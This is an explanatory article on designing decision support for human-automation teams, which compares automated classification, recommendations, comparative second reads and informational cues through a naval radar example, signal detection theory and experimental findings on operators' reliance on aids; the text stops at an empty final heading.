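# Automated classification or comparative information: designing decision support for human-automation teams

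## What is the choice between deciding and comparing?

Many jobs consist largely of classifying cases. A radiologist decides whether a scan shows a tumour, a sonar operator decides whether a sound comes from a submarine, and a threat analyst decides whether a message calls for alarm. An automated classifier can now do the same work on the same data, and it may make different mistakes. Whoever designs the workplace must decide how to use the classifier's answer. It can take effect by itself, serve as a recommendation to the person who decides, or be shown only after that person has answered, as a comparison. Researchers in medicine, management and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined this choice, mostly under different names.

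A naval example shows the alternatives. An operator on a warship sees a contact (an object that the sensors have detected but nobody has yet identified) on a radar screen, and must call it hostile or not hostile. The contact is small, it is coming closer, and it has twice turned just after the warship turned. But there is a fishing ground nearby, and fishing boats wander. A classifier, from here on "the automation", has processed the same radar data and classified the contact as "hostile". Without help, the operator would say "not hostile". This task is ordinary at sea. The "watchstanders" in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* must search for, detect and classify every aircraft and surface vessel in the area where their group of ships operates.

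### Five designs for one contact

Under delegated classification, the automation's "hostile" label goes straight into the ship's record of its surroundings, and the crew acts on it. The operator may see the label afterwards, perhaps as one line in a long list, but does not judge the contact. According to a U.S. Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, the operator becomes a supervisor of automated processes. That supervision can be close or absent. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish arrangements in which people oversee what an AI system does from those in which it acts without oversight. An operator who weighs the radar data and overrules the label has gone back to deciding, but only for that contact.

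With a recommendation, the operator sees the label "hostile" alongside the contact's radar data before reaching a view. The operator then answers once, and that answer takes effect whether or not it matches the label. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, built a laboratory task of this kind. Participants steered their own ship and watched six others to find the one that was responding to their movements. An algorithm highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half of the participants also received a written reason for the highlight. Participants could accept the algorithm's choice or keep manoeuvring until they had seen enough to choose for themselves.

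In comparative classification, the operator classifies first. The operator studies the radar data with no label on the screen and enters "not hostile". Only then does the automation's label, "hostile", appear next to the entry. The operator can keep or change the first answer, and the operator's final answer takes effect. If the operator has only a vague leaning when the label appears, there is no first judgement to compare it with, and the design merely delays the automation's recommendation.

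A mismatch alert works the same way until the operator enters a class. The software then compares that class with the automation's and displays the automation's only if they differ. Here they differ, so the operator sees "hostile" and can reconsider before the final answer takes effect. If the operator had entered "hostile", the screen would not have changed and the entry would have stood. An operator who knows how the system works can infer from an unchanged screen that the automation's class was the same, but that inference is safe only if the automation was running and had a usable signal.

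Informational support does not label the contact. The automation might mark the two turns that followed the warship's own turns, measure how directly the contact is approaching, or bring up earlier contacts with similar tracks and known identities. Only the operator classifies the contact, using this information and the radar data. However, showing six cues for "hostile" and none against it is almost the same as recommending that class.

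In every design except delegation, the operator's answer takes effect. That alone does not establish the operator's causal responsibility, which is how much of the outcome the operator determined.

### One design under several names

The comparative design has no settled name, so a reader who searches for only one term will miss much of the work on it. Radiologists call it a second reader, although that phrase can also mean a second radiologist. Some defence researchers call it shadowing, which is an awkward term in a naval setting because Patton and colleagues' task uses "shadowing" for a hostile ship copying the participant's movements. Management researchers use "ex post advice", which in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* means AI advice that a physician receives after making an initial diagnosis. The paper contrasts this with "ex ante advice", which arrives with the clinical information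 and is therefore a recommendation in the sense used here.

Two other pairs of terms describe the order in which the human and the AI act. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls recommendation the "AI-first" workflow and comparative classification the "human-first" one. Gomez and colleagues distinguish "AI-first" from "AI-follow" assistance in a review of 105 empirical studies, which Woolley and colleagues summarise. The review has a separate heading, "secondary assistance", for systems that provide supporting information rather than a solution, which is close to informational support. As an alternative to both AI-first and human-first workflows, the computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system offers evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering.

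These terms are not perfect synonyms. The operator's first answer is an "initial judgement" in one definition, a "provisional decision" in another and an "initial diagnosis" in a third. An operator who holds a provisional view may not have committed to as much as a physician who has made a diagnosis. None of these vocabularies has a separate word for the mismatch alert. Anyone comparing studies has to look at what the operator did before the automation's class appeared, whichever term the study uses.

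### What the stages of automation leave out

The best-known framework for describing such systems comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions. Information acquisition is collecting data, here the radar returns. Information analysis is interpreting the data, for example by joining successive returns into a track and working out whether that track converges with the warship's course. Decision and action selection, or decision selection for short, is picking one option, here "hostile" over "not hostile". Action implementation is carrying the choice out, for example by entering the class in the ship's record or sending a warning. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees.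 The framework does not cover the order of judgements.

Placing a classifier on this scheme requires deciding whether a label such as "hostile" is the end of the analysis or the start of the decision. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) distinguishes an aid that only diagnoses the current state of affairs from one that also advises what to do about it. By that standard, "hostile" is a diagnosis, and advice begins with something like "turn away". But for an operator whose task ends with classifying the contact, choosing the class is the decision. The table below follows this second reading.

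| Design | How far the automation goes | Who commits to a class first | Whose class takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated classification | Through decision selection, and on to action implementation when it enters the class | Automation | Automation |
| Recommendation | Decision selection, as a proposal | Automation | Operator |
| Comparative classification | Decision selection, as a proposal | Operator | Operator |
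| Mismatch alert | Decision selection, as a proposal that appears only if the classes differ | Operator | Operator |
| Informational support | Information analysis | Operator, who alone gives a class | Operator |

Recommendation, comparative classification and the mismatch alert have the same stage and level of automation in the model, and they would still match if the label were counted as analysis. The classifier can be identical in all three, and so can its output for this contact. They differ only in whether the operator had already committed to an answer when the output appeared and, for the mismatch alert, whether it appeared at all. A specification that gives only the stage and level of automation would therefore let an engineer build any of the three.

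The scheme proposed by Parasuraman and colleagues has no place to record the order of judgements. This is hardly a mistake, since they wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. But they also insisted that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, and that it can impose new demands for coordination. The order of judgements is one such change, and researchers often fail to record it. When Woolley and colleagues tried to sort the registry entries of 15 clinical trials by type of interaction, they had difficulty determining the sequence of human and machine contributions from what the investigators had written.

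### Hits, misses and the criterion

Comparing the designs requires a way of scoring answers that separates different kinds of error. If a contact is hostile, the operator's answer is a hit if it is "hostile" and a miss if it is "not hostile". If the contact is harmless, "hostile" is a false alarm and "not hostile" is a correct rejection. Two incidents from the 1980s, both mentioned in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, show how serious these errors can be. Anti-ship missiles struck the USS Stark, whose crew had not recognised the attack in time, which is roughly a miss. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner by mistake, which is roughly a false alarm.

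Signal detection theory explains why operators cannot avoid both kinds of error just by deciding to. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual version. Everything the operator notices about a contact adds up to some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile contacts produce more of this evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap, so an erratic fishing boat can look more hostile than a patient attacker. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence for hostile contacts and the average for harmless ones, in standard deviations of the evidence. An operator with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance, and one with a d′ of 5 is close to perfect.

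The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the operator starts to say "hostile". Suppose that the operator's d′ is 2, that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for hostile and harmless contacts, and that the criterion lies midway between the two averages. The operator will call about 84 of every 100 hostile contacts hostile, and about 16 of every 100 harmless ones. If intelligence suggests that an attack is likely and the operator lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, hits rise to about 93 in 100, but false alarms rise to about 31 in 100. If the operator instead raises the criterion by half a standard deviation from the midpoint, for fear of shooting at fishermen, hits fall to about 69 in 100 and false alarms to about 7.

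Through all of this, the operator's ability to tell attackers from fishing boats has not changed. This matters when assessing any support design, because if a new display only makes operators readier to say "hostile", the number of hits will rise, and anyone who counts only hits will mistake that for an improvement. The best criterion depends on how common hostile contacts are and how much harm each kind of error does, neither of which depends on the operator's eyesight or skill.

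The automation has its own sensitivity and criterion. Its designers can set the criterion low, so that it misses few attackers but labels many fishing boats "hostile", or high, with the opposite effect. The operator and the automation may err on different contacts, so their two answers together can provide more information than either alone. How much more depends on both sensitivities and on how often their errors coincide.

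The order of judgements directly affects the operator's criterion. In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 and Bartlett and McCarley describe, the automation classifies a contact first and the operator adjusts to its answer. The operator needs less evidence than usual to say "hostile" if the automation has classified the contact as hostile, and more if it has not. An ideal operator would shift the criterion further the more reliable the automation is. This model describes recommendation. In comparative classification, the operator gives a first answer before any label could shift the criterion for that contact, so the label can affect only whether the operator keeps or revises that answer. The first answer may still differ slightly from one given without automation, because an operator who expects a check may be less careful or more willing to take a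 risk.

### Trust and reliance

Whether the operator adjusts to the automation's class at all is a matter of reliance, which is a behaviour and is easily confused with trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to connect trust to reliance. In this model, beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. The naval operator may trust the classifier and still have no time to look at its output. An overworked operator may follow it without much trust, because checking forty contacts by hand is impossible.

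The difference matters when something goes wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the possible benefit. Human factors researchers call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse." Both terms describe behavior, so explaining either by trust requires separate evidence about attitudes. Pharmer and colleagues therefore collect trust ratings and separately count how often participants comply with the aid.

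Reliance also takes a different form in each design. Under delegation, it means leaving the automation on and not intervening. With informational support, it means giving weight to the cues on the screen, which is hard to observe. With a mismatch alert, it includes taking an unchanged screen as confirmation. With a recommendation, reliance is hard to measure because an operator who sees "hostile" and answers "hostile" may have followed the label or reached the same class from the radar data. Comparative classification makes reliance easier to detect because it records the operator's first entry. An operator who enters "not hostile", sees the automation's "hostile" and changes the entry has given weight to the automation's class, or at least taken it as a reason to look at the contact again.

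## How much can a second classification add?

An operator who has entered "not hostile" and then sees "hostile" from the automation must decide how much weight to give the automation's answer. Signal detection theory describes what an ideal operator would do, which sets an upper limit on how much a team can gain by combining two classifications.

Suppose that half of all contacts are hostile and that misses and false alarms do equal harm. The operator's sensitivity, d′h, is 1.5 and the automation's, d′a, is 2.0. With the criterion midway between the two averages, a judge's share of correct answers is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d′/2. The operator alone is therefore right about 77% of the time and the automation alone about 84%. Delegating every decision to the automation would gain seven percentage points, so the operator's judgement adds accuracy only if the team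 is right more than 84% of the time.

### Combining the evidence

In the best case, the automation reports how much evidence it has as a number, and the operator can do the same. If their errors are independent, the ideal team adds the two numbers together after multiplying each by the sensitivity of the judge it came from. The average of this sum is higher for hostile contacts than for harmless ones by d′h² + d′a², and its standard deviation is √(d′h² + d′a²). Dividing the first by the second gives the team's sensitivity:

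d′team = √(d′h² + d′a²)

In the example this is √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5, and the team is right about 89% of the time.

The exact weights matter little here. A team that gives both numbers equal weight has a sensitivity of (d′h + d′a)/√2, which is 2.47. But with equal weights, the team does worse than the stronger judge alone once the weaker judge's d′ falls below about 41% of the stronger judge's. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, which reports experiments on pairs of people, starts from a similar expectation that a pair should outperform its better member only when the two are about equally sensitive.

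### When both judges make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is generous, because the operator and the automation use the same radar returns. A fishing boat that happens to turn just after the warship will look hostile to both. The same problem arises when a radiologist and an algorithm read the same scan.

The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is the correlation between the operator's evidence and the automation's among contacts of the same true class. Agreement alone does not establish it, since two good judges will often agree simply because both are right. If the evidence follows bell curves with equal spread, the best possible team sensitivity is given by:

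d′team² = (d′h² + d′a² − 2ρd′hd′a)/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.25/0.75, or 4.33, so the team's d′ is 2.08 and its accuracy is about 85%. This operator can therefore add one percentage point to the automation's 84%, compared with five for an independent operator.

The ideal weights also change and are now proportional to d′h − ρd′a for the operator and d′a − ρd′h for the automation, which here means 0.5 and 1.25. At ρ = 0.75 the operator's weight reaches zero and the team does no better than the automation alone. In general, the weaker judge contributes nothing when ρ equals the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger's. Above that value the formula gives a gain again, but the team could obtain it only by subtracting the operator's evidence to cancel noise that both judges share, which seems impractical on a warship.

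The most sensitive classifier therefore does not always give the team the highest sensitivity. An automation with a d′ of only 1.5 that uses a separate sensor, and so makes independent errors, would raise the team's d′ to 2.12, slightly higher than with the more sensitive automation when ρ is 0.5.

### What a yes/no label loses

Many aids report only a class. Suppose that the operator also remembers only "hostile" or "not hostile", and that errors are again independent. The two will agree on about 69 of every 100 contacts, and 95% of those shared answers will be right. On the other 31 contacts, the automation will be right 61% of the time, so the best policy is to accept its answer in every disagreement. This yields 84% accuracy, the same as the automation alone, although the comparison does let the operator see which answers are doubtful.

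*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that considering an aid's advice is useful only if the user can recognise the situations in which the aid, or the user alone, is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the user would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it.

The operator can contribute a sense of how strong the evidence is. Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model shows how to use this sense, with each label from the automation lowering or raising the operator's criterion. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the formulas.

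In the example, the automation's labels are right 84 times in 100, so the odds in favour of any label are about 5.3 to 1. The operator should overrule a label only when the radar data favour the other class by more than 5.3 to 1. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, this puts the criterion 1.11 standard deviations below the midpoint after "hostile" and 1.11 above it after "not hostile". Out of 100 contacts, the operator will correct nearly six of the automation's 16 or so wrong labels and wrongly overrule nearly three of the 84 correct ones. The final classifications are about 87% correct, with a d′ of 2.27.

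The bare label therefore retains about three of the five points that shared evidence could have added to the automation's accuracy. The rest are lost because the screen shows "hostile" whether the contact barely passed the automation's criterion or passed it by a wide margin.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best attainable result for many pairs of sensitivities. They found a convenient approximation:

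d′team ≈ √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3d′hd′a)

For the naval example this gives 2.31, close to the exact figure. Their calculations show that a second judge helps most when the two are equally good. Two judges who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If a person with a d′ of 1 gets an aid with a d′ of 0.5, the team reaches only 1.08. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the team reaches 2.06, hardly more than the aid alone.

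These figures all assume that the operator shifts the criterion by the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar also varied the size of the shift. If it is too small, the team's performance falls towards that of the human alone, and if it is too large, towards that of the aid alone. Either error can substantially reduce performance when the human and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity. An operator who gives a poor aid too much weight does worse than without it, and if the operator gives an excellent aid too little weight, the team does worse than the aid would alone.

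*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports a similar pattern in an airport screening experiment. Certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31, compared with 1.32 for novices. A diagnostic aid improved detection among the novices but made no significant difference to the certified screeners. But the difference in the aid's effect between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

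### When targets are rare

Laboratory experiments often show targets on half of all trials, but hostile contacts at sea are rare. Suppose that 1 contact in 100 is hostile and the automation is unchanged, so its d′ is still 2.0. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the automation labels about 84 of them correctly. It also labels about 1,571 of the 9,900 harmless contacts "hostile". Only 84 of its 1,655 "hostile" labels are therefore right, or about 5%. Its "not hostile" labels are wrong only about once in 500 cases.

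The alarm is still useful evidence. The "hostile" label multiplies the odds of an attack by 5.3, as before, which changes them from 99 to 1 against to about 19 to 1 against. An operator who considered a missed attacker and a false alarm equally harmful should therefore say "hostile" only if the radar data favoured an attack by more than about 19 to 1, and would miss most attackers. But few captains would consider the two errors equally harmful. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the ideal criterion, if missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this difference offsets the rarity of attacks, and the criterion is the same as when half the contacts were hostile. The operator should then usually accept the "hostile" label, even though about 19 in 20 of these labels are false.

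The designer can make the automation's alarms more credible by raising its criterion. An increase of one standard deviation would make about 18% of its "hostile" labels correct, but the automation would then miss half the attackers. Percentage correct doesn't help the designer choose between these settings, since a machine that labeled everything "not hostile" would score 99%.

Even without an aid, people miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear, as Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Kunar also notes that earlier studies found computer-generated marks helpful when correct and harmful when wrong. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), operators comply less with an alert as its false alarm rate rises, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

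Decision support can still help. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, tested aids with common and with rare targets. They found that decision support improved sensitivity, but that participants worked less efficiently when response times were considered. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, used a task closer to the naval one and found that a decision aid helped participants combine several cues and adjust to how common each kind of contact was.

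### How close people come to the limit

Bartlett and McCarley tested these limits most directly. Across three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university judged whether images of random blue and orange dots, presented as samples of a fictional mineral, were mostly blue or mostly orange. The difference was small, as each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising both with and without an automated aid, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

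The aid had a d′ of 3, which made it right 93% of the time, and the instructions gave participants that figure. Its answer appeared before the image, so the design was a recommendation. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence as a number, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it named only the colour. The third experiment added a running score, in which participants gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for an error.

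The aid raised average accuracy across the two kinds of image from about 84% or 85% to about 90%. Participants could have scored 93% by copying the aid every time, but they overruled it often enough to score lower.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with what seven rules for combining two judgements would have achieved, given the participant's unaided sensitivity and the aid's. The table applies the same rules to the naval example and shows how far the participants fell below each rule, averaged over all three experiments.

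| Rule | Team d′ in the naval example | Participants' shortfall in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting: add both amounts of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting: give both amounts of evidence equal weight | 2.47 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion: shift the criterion by the ideal amount after each label | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| No/no: say "no target" only if both judges do | 2.19 | 0.46 |
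| Best decides: always follow the more sensitive judge | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching: follow the aid with a probability equal to its reliability, and otherwise the operator | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip: settle disagreements at random | 1.74 | None; participants were 0.27 better |

The no/no rule would be less useful on a ship than its d′ suggests. It calls so many harmless contacts hostile that its accuracy in the naval example is only 81%, and d′ does not penalize those errors.

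Participants did clearly worse than the five most efficient rules but clearly better than a coin flip. Their sensitivity was closest to that of probability matching, and the difference could be due to chance. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use probability matching to roughly forecast how well an aided operator will do. For the naval example, the forecast is 83%, six points better than the operator alone and one point worse than the automation alone. Because the rule only mixes the operator's and the automation's answers, it can never predict that a team will beat both.

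Patton and colleagues describe this kind of gap as a general finding, with human-automation teams performing somewhere between the human alone and the automation alone. The gap may be larger for luggage screening than for coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants fell far short of the ideal, and much further short than in earlier work with abstract images.

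However, some teams can do well even when the average team does not. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Their average accuracy with this help stayed below the system's own, but 46.3% of them matched or exceeded the system.

### Why operators lose the gain

Probability matching predicts sensitivity fairly well, but participants were probably not using it, because their answers would then have leaned much more strongly towards the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley estimated that participants placed their criterion 0.54 standard deviations below the midpoint after one label and 0.60 above it after the other. The ideal was 1.19 in both directions, so participants moved the criterion the right way but only about half as far as they should have. This resembles "sluggish beta", a long-established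 tendency to adjust the criterion too little when targets become more or less common or the penalties for errors change.

A second explanation, that participants sometimes deferred to the aid and at other times ignored it, fitted the data equally well. The first explanation predicts that an operator who is very sure of what the radar shows is more likely to overrule the automation than one who is unsure, while the second predicts that confidence makes no difference. Bartlett and McCarley favoured the first, partly because the second fitted best only when it allowed every participant a different rate of deference, anywhere from never to always.

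In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested both accounts in two experiments with numerical readings, using an easier and a harder version of the task. The best-fitting model combined the two accounts, with each participant either shifting the criterion or following a policy of occasional deference on any given trial. If that is right, an operator's agreement with the automation may come from careful weighing on one contact and copying on the next.

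The loss grows as the aid gets better, because users fail to rely more heavily on an aid as it becomes more useful. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis supervised by McCarley, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Participants came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, but only because the ideal response to a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. They fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an operator has most to gain from the aid.

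People can also give an aid too much weight. In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system they were controlling. People seem to give an aid moderate weight almost regardless of its quality, which is too much for a worthless aid and too little for an excellent one.

Results on speed are no more encouraging. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students classified shapes as circles or ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right half the time, or no aid. Comparisons of whole response-time distributions showed that participants generally processed the shapes no more efficiently with the better aid than alone, even when its answer was correct. The aids did help with difficult shapes. Reliability affected performance less when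 the experimenters mixed aids of different reliability at random, presumably because participants found it harder to learn which aid to pay attention to.

### Would more information from the aid help?

Displaying a number for the strength of the automation's evidence did not make the aid more helpful in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, although in theory it should restore information that a label alone leaves out. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that displayed the number, and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Participants seem to have disregarded the number.

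Using the aid perfectly would have been demanding, because participants would have had to know how their own evidence and the aid's were distributed and then compute a weighted average for each image. But they could have gained part of the benefit with a simple rule, following the aid when its number was high and their own judgment when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were saving effort. The scoring system in the third experiment made no clear difference, although five points on a screen are a weak incentive.

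The wider evidence on graded aids is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley cite several studies in which people did better with graded alarms than with yes/no alarms, and others that found no such benefit. Later results lean towards no benefit. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid displayed its judgement and found no effect on how much people depended on it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* found that displaying an aid's confidence did not improve accuracy when participants had to choose between two plans.

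People can sometimes use another judge's confidence. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people working with an aid that gave its answer and its certainty were considerably less efficient than pairs of people working together. The difficulty of combining uncertain judgements is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pairs face it too. But two people can discuss a case, which a person can't do with an aid that displays "2.14".

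### Where real tasks depart from the model

The formulas assume that the automation's label doesn't change the operator's own evidence, which is doubtful. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto which suggested that people may become more or less sensitive depending on whether an alert is present, perhaps because an alert makes them look more carefully. By contrast, in an older experiment by Ingleby, listeners who tried to detect a sound with the help of a visual cue seemed to pay less attention to the sound when the cue was highly valid, although the sound alone was still the better source of information. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 when working alone may therefore have a different d′ once the automation is running.

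The model also treats sensitivities and costs as known and fixed. On a ship, the automation's d′ may be lower against an opponent who imitates fishing boats than it was on the test range, and neither the operator nor the designer may know how much lower. Estimating ρ is even harder because it requires many contacts whose true identities are later confirmed, and hostile contacts are rare.

Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid with little effect on detection may still save effort or help an operator keep track of the wider situation, though it may also add to the workload. They ask designers to specify any such benefit and demonstrate it.

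Finally, in the model, each judge has a fixed amount of evidence about each case. This was true of the dot images, but it is not true of a ship's radar or of Patton and colleagues' task, in which participants could keep manoeuvring. If a disagreement leads the operator to turn the ship again and see whether the contact follows, the team gains evidence that neither of the first two classifications was based on, and it may exceed the limit calculated from them.

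## Is it better to give operators an answer or information?

An operator who turns the ship again to see whether the contact follows is still gathering evidence. The design of the aid probably affects how often operators do this. A "hostile" label is a recommendation, and it gives the operator a reason to stop looking. Informational support, such as a marker on the contact's two suspicious turns, gives the operator something to examine. The operator makes the decision in both cases.

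### The case for each design

Giving operators an answer saves time. In the ship-finding task of Patton and colleagues, participants often complied with the algorithm's highlight, which made them faster and more accurate. An answer also spares operators the hardest part of the work, which is combining cues that point in different directions, such as deciding how heavily to weigh two suspicious turns against a nearby fishing ground. A classifier trained on thousands of contacts may do this better than a tired operator.

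The argument for information is that it leaves the operator knowing more when something goes wrong. An operator who has studied the track can explain why the contact looked harmless, and can carry on if the automation stops. Psychologists have also found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect). An operator who works out a contact's class may therefore remember more about the contact than one who reads the class off the screen.

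Errors may also be easier to catch when the automation provides information. If it marks a turn that never happened, the operator can see the mistake by looking at the track, whereas checking the label "hostile" requires doing the whole classification again. A wrong cue may also do limited damage if the other cues are sound, although one faulty track can corrupt several cues at once. Operators seem to want access to the underlying data. In Rummel's (1995) evaluation of early versions of a military decision support system, users asked to see the raw data when deciding whether to engage a contact.

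In theory, giving operators information can produce a better result than giving them an answer, because an answer leaves out part of the automation's evidence. But this advantage depends on operators combining evidence well, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the aid showed how strong its evidence was. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether people do better with an answer or with information.

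### When the aid is right and when it is wrong

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made one of the earliest direct comparisons, using an air-defence task in which an imperfect aid gave some participants status information about a target and others a recommendation. When the aid worked, performance tended to improve with more automation. When it was wrong, however, a recommendation harmed performance more than status information did, according to a summary by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

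Pilots showed a similar pattern in a flight simulator. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that described the icing problem, and one had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. The pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder varied the accuracy of the aid, the familiarity of the icing condition, when icing began and the use of the autopilot.

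Both the status display, which gave pilots information, and the command display, which gave them instructions, helped when they were accurate. When either was inaccurate, pilots handled the ice worse than pilots who had no aid. Their performance suffered most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a command-and-control task, where participants had to decide which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. An informational aid listed data on the possible pairings, while decision aids recommended what to choose. The aids were right 60% or 80% of the time. Correct aids again improved performance, but wrong ones harmed performance more when they recommended a decision than when they only gave information. This difference was clearest with the 80% reliable aids, which participants had some reason to stop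 checking.

In a smaller experiment with eight helicopter pilots, however, a display that suggested a single trajectory impaired their choice of route. The alternative display showed the limits within which any safe trajectory had to lie and left the choice to the pilot.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields such as medicine and space flight unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. This is stricter than their results require. Let G be the extra accuracy that a recommendation gives when the aid is right, and let L be the extra accuracy that information gives when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right with probability p, the recommendation is better on average when

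pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L).

Suppose that operators given a recommendation answer 95% of cases correctly when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong, while operators given information answer 90% and 70% correctly. The recommendation's gain when the aid is right (G) is then 5 percentage points, and its loss when the aid is wrong (L) is 30, so the recommendation is better if the aid is right more than about 86% of the time. With the naval automation, which is right 84% of the time, the two designs would be almost equal, with operators answering 86% of cases correctly with the recommendation and 87% with information.

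Average accuracy is not all that matters, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a mistake does three times as much harm in the cases that the automation gets wrong, L counts three times and the threshold rises to about 95%. L may also grow as the aid improves, because operators have less reason to check it. A designer therefore can't assume that G and L measured with a mediocre aid will stay the same after an upgrade.

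### A status display can contain an answer

These experiments are less direct evidence about classification than they seem. A display that diagnoses an icing condition leaves the pilot to choose a response, but the automation still makes the diagnosis, just as it would if it applied the label "hostile".

For an operator whose task is to assign a class, the icing experiment therefore compared two kinds of answer. It supports stopping the automation before it recommends an action, but it bears only by analogy on whether the automation should stop earlier, before it gives a class. The command-and-control experiment is more relevant to that question because its informational aid left participants to choose among the possible pairings themselves.

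The analogy is reasonable up to a point, because both cases leave the operator something to work out, and doing so may expose the automation's error. But a pilot who accepts a wrong diagnosis and reasons correctly from it will still do the wrong thing. An operator given cues without a classification at least has a chance of noticing that the diagnosis does not fit.

### The better form can change with the task

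Researchers on business decision support have asked a similar question by comparing suggestive guidance, which proposes what the user should do, with informative guidance, which supplies relevant facts and leaves the conclusion to the user. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* (Montazemi, Wang and colleagues, 1996) compared the two in two experiments with a total of 282 participants. The tasks concerned problem formulation, the stage where people work out what kind of problem they have.

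In the experiment with the simpler task, computer support improved performance, and participants did significantly better with suggestions than with information. With the more complex task, however, participants who received information outperformed both those who received suggestions and those who had only pencil and paper. Suggestions gave no significant advantage over pencil and paper.

One possible explanation is that people can easily see whether a suggestion fits a simple problem, so they can use it with little effort. In a complex problem, they may not understand the suggestion well enough to know when to follow it. That would fit *Leaving money on the table*, in which participants fell furthest below the ideal use of a diagnostic aid when the task was hardest. But Montazemi and colleagues used a different task in each experiment, so some difference other than complexity could have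 produced the reversal. Problem formulation also differs considerably from sorting a contact into one of two classes.

The sensor can matter too. A doctoral project completed in 2017 examined decision support for people interpreting images from several sensors. These ranged from electro-optical sensors, whose images look much like photographs, to synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and can make a familiar object hard to recognise. The researcher measured accuracy and decision time, tracked eye movements, and asked participants about their trust and confidence. The way participants used the support varied with how literal the sensor's images were.

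The value of a cue may depend on whether the operator can check it. When a box marks a vehicle in a photograph, most people can see whether there is a vehicle inside. The same box on a radar image may contain only bright specks, so an inexperienced analyst has to trust the cue, much as if it were a recommendation. Sonar has the same problem, because a marked frequency means little to someone who does not know which engines produce it. A design that worked with cameras therefore needs new tests before anyone uses it with radar or sonar.

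### What happens when the automation stops

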